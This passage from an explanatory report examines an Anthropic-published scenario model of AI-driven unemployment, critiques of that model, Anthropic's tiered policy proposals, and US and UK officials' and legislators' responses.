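McCrory is also one of the five economists who built the scenario model that Anthropic published in September 2026, along with Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher and Tess Cotter. The model treats the economy as many tasks. It calculates how much of the economy's work involves AI by multiplying the share of tasks AI can affect by how often people use it for those tasks. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks by 2030 and people use it 60% of the time, so it is involved in 30% of the work. The model's starting values for mid-2026 put that share at 1.4%.

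The next number is the automation share, the part of that work that AI does in place of a person. Income from automated work shifts from wages to the owners of capital. New tasks can bring some work back to people. The modest scenario assumes one new task for every two that AI automates, the substantial scenario one for every four, and the extreme scenario none.

All this reduces demand for knowledge workers, the model's term for people in management, professional, sales and office occupations. Their wages would have to fall for all of them to keep their jobs, but in the model wages close only half the gap to that lower level each year, so employers lay off the people they don't want at the higher wage. Those people then look for work, mostly in other occupations, which is hard because a software engineer, for example, can't quickly become an electrician. In normal times, an hour spent looking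 for a job outside one's own group is only 17% as effective as an hour spent looking within it. In the extreme scenario, that falls to 4%.

The scenarios give the following results for the start of 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
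| Knowledge workers' wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Labor share of income (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Only the extreme scenario produces unemployment within Amodei's range, and then only near the bottom. If wages adjust much more slowly than assumed, unemployment in that scenario reaches 15.2%, still well below 20%. If wages adjust immediately, unemployment is only 3.1%, but knowledge workers earn 42% less than they would have without AI. Much the same shock could therefore sharply reduce many people's incomes while unemployment stayed low.

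In the extreme scenario, the economy also grows by 15% a year. Workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, because their 45% share of a much larger economy nearly equals 60% of the smaller one. The owners of capital receive the whole gain. Amodei described a gloomier scenario to Axios, with 10% growth and a fifth of people without jobs.

November's 4.0% unemployment rate doesn't help in choosing between the scenarios, because they barely diverge until after 2027. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*) that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains were growing.

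The economists also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. They ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment at 4.6%, although only 3,259 people had answered every question needed for the calculation. About 10% of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario, according to *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's public guide to the model.

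### How far to trust the model

The model assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, so it can show what Amodei's forecast requires but not how likely it is. Some factors it leaves out would make unemployment worse. Laid-off workers spend less, which can cost other people their jobs, but the model doesn't include this fall in demand. It also leaves out advanced robots, so construction and care work remain available to people leaving offices. A government response, which the model also omits, would probably lower unemployment, since officials could support spending or help people move between occupations.

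Eighteen outside economists, among them Acemoglu and Autor, commented on a draft. Some questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all. Their doubt concerns a central assumption that when AI helps someone do a task faster, extra demand makes up for only half the labor saved. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of how strongly demand responds vary widely. At the high end, demand would grow more than enough to keep everyone busy, which is the Jevons paradox Amodei invoked in May. Other reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, or that the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

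That last criticism matters because Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves AI, along with rapid adoption. Some evidence now supports the first condition. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This makes the extreme scenario harder to dismiss, but the finding concerns one company, which redacted much of the evidence, and well-specified tasks are the easiest part of most office jobs to hand over to AI.

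Faster research also doesn't make employers adopt AI faster. If AI could affect half of all tasks by 2030, as in the extreme scenario, but people used it for only a fifth of those tasks, as in the modest scenario, it would be involved in 10% of the economy's work. That is slightly less than in the substantial scenario, where unemployment is 4.6%.

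## What Anthropic proposes and what officials have said and done

Anthropic published its first set of policy ideas on 14 October 2025, a month after the Washington symposium where outside experts had presented some of them. It sorted nine groups of proposals by how much disruption AI might cause, and said they didn't necessarily represent its own positions. Four were meant for almost any scenario: training subsidies, tax breaks for retraining staff, closing corporate tax loopholes, and faster permits for data centers and power lines. Faster permits would also help Anthropic expand. Help for displaced workers and taxes on AI were meant for measurable job losses and falling wages. Public investment funds, a value-added tax and new taxes on business wealth were meant for dramatic job losses.

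Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass propose paying employers $10,000 a year for each formal trainee position, using money that now subsidizes higher education. The grant would encourage companies to hire beginners, which matters because weak hiring of young people is the clearest warning sign in the data so far. But some employers would collect the grant for trainees they would have hired anyway.

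Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning propose Automation Adjustment Assistance, modeled on a US program that retrained and supported workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It would start at about $700 million a year, enough to spend $10,000 on each of 70,000 people, and would grow or shrink with displacement. Officials would have to decide which job losses AI had caused. If a company hired fewer people after buying AI, the people it would otherwise have hired could not apply, because they had not lost a job.

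Lee Lockwood and Anton Korinek want researchers to study a token tax, a tax on AI output measured in small units of text called tokens. A tax on tokens sold to end users would work much like a sales tax as long as people buy most of what the economy produces. If AI systems came to use most of the economy's resources, governments might collect more by taxing computing power, though that would discourage investment in it.

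### The Economic Policy Framework

Anthropic (2026) set out its own positions in the Economic Policy Framework, published alongside Amodei's June essay. The framework covers AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, so it isn't designed for the much more capable AI that Amodei expects. It aims to give workers and the economy more time to adapt. Anthropic first wants governments to collect better data, including compulsory reports from AI companies and other firms, and to set up a small unit to watch for early signs of trouble. It also wants states to modernize the computer systems that pay unemployment benefits, which couldn't handle the number of claims during the pandemic. Its other proposals depend on the unemployment rate.

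At about 5% unemployment, Anthropic's main proposal is to give every American an investment account. The federal government already opens accounts for newborns, and Anthropic would extend them to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, then to everyone of working age. According to Anthropic's summary of the framework, the accounts can currently hold only index funds. The company would also let them hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts won't cushion job losses that come soon. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 invested in 2026 would be worth about $1,300 in 2030, when Amodei's forecast ends, and about $15,000 after 40 years.

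Wage insurance would help sooner. If a paralegal lost a $60,000 job and took another at $45,000, insurance that covered half the gap would pay her $7,500 a year for a limited time. Anthropic cites US evidence that such insurance raises employment enough to pay for itself, because the government saves on unemployment benefits and collects more income tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Traditional government retraining programs also have an uneven record, but shorter courses tied to particular employers and industries have raised participants' incomes significantly. Anthropic also proposes tax credits for companies that move staff into new roles when they adopt AI, though it warns that these can prop up unproductive firms.

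At about 10%, Anthropic would prioritize unemployment insurance. A program dating from 1970 extends benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but the extensions can start late and vary between states, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency ones. Anthropic suggests making the extensions automatic and uniform. It cites research from the Great Recession and the pandemic in which longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. It would also add monthly payments for people who have used up their benefits or searched unsuccessfully for a first job.

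At this level Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives to manage how fast companies displace workers. It wants the same rules for every firm, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals. It doesn't specify the rules, which could be anything from a longer notice period before layoffs to a tax on each job cut, and these would have very different effects.

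If unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, Anthropic expects many people to need long-term replacement income. Benefits would move toward a common minimum, since it is hard to justify paying people in proportion to their old salaries for years. Governments would also need new revenue, because they tax wages more heavily than capital and wages would be a shrinking share of income. Anthropic lists higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use as possible sources. It also lists universal basic income, public funds that invest in AI, and shared ownership of AI companies as ways to distribute the money. It isn't ready to advocate any of these options.

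### Unemployment as a trigger

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because it is familiar and the government measures it regularly. But the rate doesn't count displaced workers who stop looking for a job. Scheid (2026) reported that in June 2026 unemployment fell to 4.2%, its lowest point in a year, while the share of people working or looking for work fell to 61.5%, the lowest since early 2021. Retirement doesn't fully explain the fall in that share, because it also fell by 0.6 percentage points in one month among people aged 25 to 54.

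The unemployment rate also leaves out some of the young people Amodei is worried about. A graduate looking for a first job counts as unemployed, but one who gives up looking, or stays at university because jobs are scarce, does not. The hiring rate might give an earlier warning. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, told Scheid that before the pandemic a hiring rate as low as that of May 2026 typically went with unemployment of 8.2%. But hiring can be slow for many reasons, so a low rate is stronger evidence of a problem in the job market than of AI having caused it.

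The thresholds also fit badly with Anthropic's later scenarios. The economist Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), compares growth in the extreme scenario to China's long boom. Yet unemployment in that scenario is only 12%, so the framework would treat it as a severe recession, even though workers' share of income falls to 45%, the problem the new taxes are meant to address. If wages adjusted immediately, knowledge workers' pay would suffer instead, and unemployment would be too low to reach any threshold.

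The meaning of "historical peaks" is also unclear. US unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020 and about 25% in 1933. If the peak is 25%, even the top of Amodei's 10–20% range would not trigger the worst-case measures. Anthropic also tells governments to watch wages, underemployment, labor force participation and labor's share of income, but it sets no thresholds for them. Adding some would fix much of the problem.

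Anthropic would treat a temporary shock differently from a lasting fall in demand for human labor. Both could produce 10% unemployment, so no unemployment threshold would show whether the jobs are coming back.

### What a 3% tax would raise

Amodei proposed his own token tax in the May 2025 Axios interview. Whenever an AI company earned money from someone's use of a model, perhaps 3% of that revenue would go to the government to redistribute. The writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. A 3% tax on that revenue would raise $3 billion a year, enough to pay for Mittal and Manning's program four times over or for 300,000 of Ball and Cass's trainees.

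It would replace very little of the lost wages. A 10% unemployment rate would mean about 10 million more unemployed people, and $3 billion shared among them comes to $300 each for the year. Raising $1 trillion, or $100,000 each, would take about $33 trillion of AI revenue, roughly the size of the US economy.

Growth in AI revenue wouldn't solve this by itself. A 3% tax could pay every displaced worker $30,000 a year only if AI companies took in $1 million a year for each of those workers. No employer would pay that to replace a junior analyst. Most of the revenue would have to come from uses that displace nobody, or the tax rate would have to be many times higher.

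In October 2025, Anthropic listed taxes on AI among its ideas for moderate disruption. Its June framework lists them only as possibilities if unemployment rises above historical peaks, so the company would face a tax on its own sales later than under the earlier list. Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" but gives no figure. Huamani reported that Amodei, in his June essay, suggested funding a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax.

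### What US officials have said

According to Albergotti, Amodei's forecast upset the Trump administration in 2025 because the administration wanted to encourage innovation and compete with China, though he quoted no official saying so. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House said AI would complement Americans' work, not replace it.

A year later President Trump was talking about sharing the profits. Datoc (2026) reported on 5 June in *Trump to meet with AI executives as he explores public stake* that he was considering a public stake in the industry. On 10 June Trump said he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public, and that if they agreed "the public will become very rich". He was still offering few details in July, according to Chow (2026) in *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*. These remarks don't mean that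 Trump has accepted Amodei's forecast, because sharing the gains is compatible with the administration's optimism about jobs.

In September 2025 Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said AI might be part of the reason young graduates were struggling to find work, but he doubted it was the main one. His successor, Kevin Warsh, told a House committee on 14 July 2026 that the labor market "appears broadly stable", though he was describing the whole market, not AI's effect on it. Cutting interest rates, the Fed's usual remedy, would work less well against job losses caused by AI than in an ordinary recession. Lower rates encourage spending, but extra spending doesn't bring back work that AI now does.

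Senator Bernie Sanders has sounded more alarmed than Amodei. In October 2025 his committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years. They relied on ChatGPT to assess which jobs were replaceable, so the figure is closer to a measure of exposure than a forecast of unemployment. Their proposals included a 32-hour week and a tax on companies that automate jobs.

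### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. It would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. Hawley argued for it by citing unnamed "experts" who projected that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, the same figures Amodei gave. Three members of the House introduced a version in June 2026. Both bills were still pending on 3 December (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). If Congress doesn't pass either before the session ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

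A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, would add questions about AI to federal surveys, track how workers move between affected jobs, and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported that most of the experts at a Senate hearing in July played down the risk of mass unemployment. One of them, Justin Heck of the group Opportunity@Work, warned that a company that automates the demanding parts of its jobs may have nobody ready to promote.

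Two Democratic bills would fund aid for workers. Senator Ron Wyden's would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), which is close to what Anthropic proposes for 10% unemployment. Senator Mark Kelly's would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers, according to *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). His bill would charge the industry without waiting for unemployment to pass its historical peaks. Erika McEntarfer, a co-author of the Stanford review that found no sign of AI in the unemployment figures, welcomed Kelly's bill.

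Some states already have laws, though these mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. In 2025 New York began asking employers who file legally required mass-layoff notices whether AI was a reason. Connecticut has had a similar requirement since October 2026, and California's governor signed one in September that takes effect in July 2027. New York's legislature has also passed a broader bill on reporting AI's effects on the workforce, and in August its supporters were urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

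New York's experience suggests that such a question may reveal little. Giella reported that no employer cited AI in a layoff notice in the first year. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts in 2026 through November for which employers gave AI as a reason, or 21% of all cuts. Companies may blame AI in public because it sounds more forward-looking than weak sales, or avoid mentioning it to a regulator. Their explanations are therefore poor evidence of how many jobs AI has displaced. Layoff notices also don't count jobs that companies never advertised.

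### British officials

Minouche Shafik, then chief economic adviser to the UK prime minister, disputed predictions of catastrophe at a Chatham House event in June 2026. She said there was "no evidence yet of massive displacement" and estimated that jobs very highly exposed to AI, such as coding, make up only 3% of the total. HRreview's *Labour market yet to show major AI impact on jobs* also quoted her as saying that some in the AI world were "talking their book", meaning promoting their own investments. She was skeptical of a basic income, which the investment minister, Lord Stockwood, had floated earlier in the year, according to The Spectator's *The surprising truth about AI and jobs* (2026). She still wanted stronger unemployment insurance and retraining, because nobody can reliably say which jobs are at risk. Anthropic recommends similar measures for moderate disruption.

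By September the government was drawing up a contingency plan for "unprecedented" job losses, according to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister (Koopman, *UK draws up contingency plan for 'unprecedented' AI job losses*, 2026). He saw no evidence that AI had reduced overall employment, but thought official figures might miss part of its effect. One technology company had told him it was hiring fewer people because it had automated some tasks. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, warned that the government would collect less tax and pay more in welfare if jobs disappeared faster than new ones appeared (International Business Times UK, *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy*, 2026).

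The measures in place are mainly research and training. In a written answer on 16 November, published as UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions said there was little evidence of employers replacing workers with AI. It listed £23 million for a new AI Economics Institute, free AI courses for every adult, and an AI taskforce that started in July. Courses in using AI would do less for people whose work AI takes over than for people it continues to help.

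### Steering AI toward helping workers

Anthropic also asks employers to train staff when they introduce AI, redesign junior roles around it, and move people into new roles when their jobs change. It wants them to decide in advance how to use the time AI saves, so that cutting staff isn't the default. Anthropic says it is helping its customers do this with training and with tools that measure how well their staff use AI. It adds that voluntary action is no substitute for government rules.

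At a Harvard forum on 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said his team wanted to test whether the company could steer AI toward augmenting workers instead of replacing them. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). He also wanted to help Anthropic understand where the public benefit conflicts with its commercial interests.

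Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and some of them will pay more for a product that saves a salary than for one that makes an employee somewhat better. Augmentation can also be profitable, especially if McCrory is right that skilled people get more out of Claude. But where automation sells better, Anthropic would lose revenue to competitors by favoring augmentation. Anthropic itself uses this argument to explain why rules on displacement must cover every firm, and it applies equally to an AI company that tries to steer its products alone.

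It would also be hard to tell whether the steering had worked. The moderator, the Harvard economist Jason Furman, asked McCrory how he would classify an AI model that replaced Furman's research assistant. McCrory said it would augment Furman and displace the assistant. The Anthropic Economic Index could record Furman's conversations with Claude as augmentation, but it cannot record the assistant's lost job.
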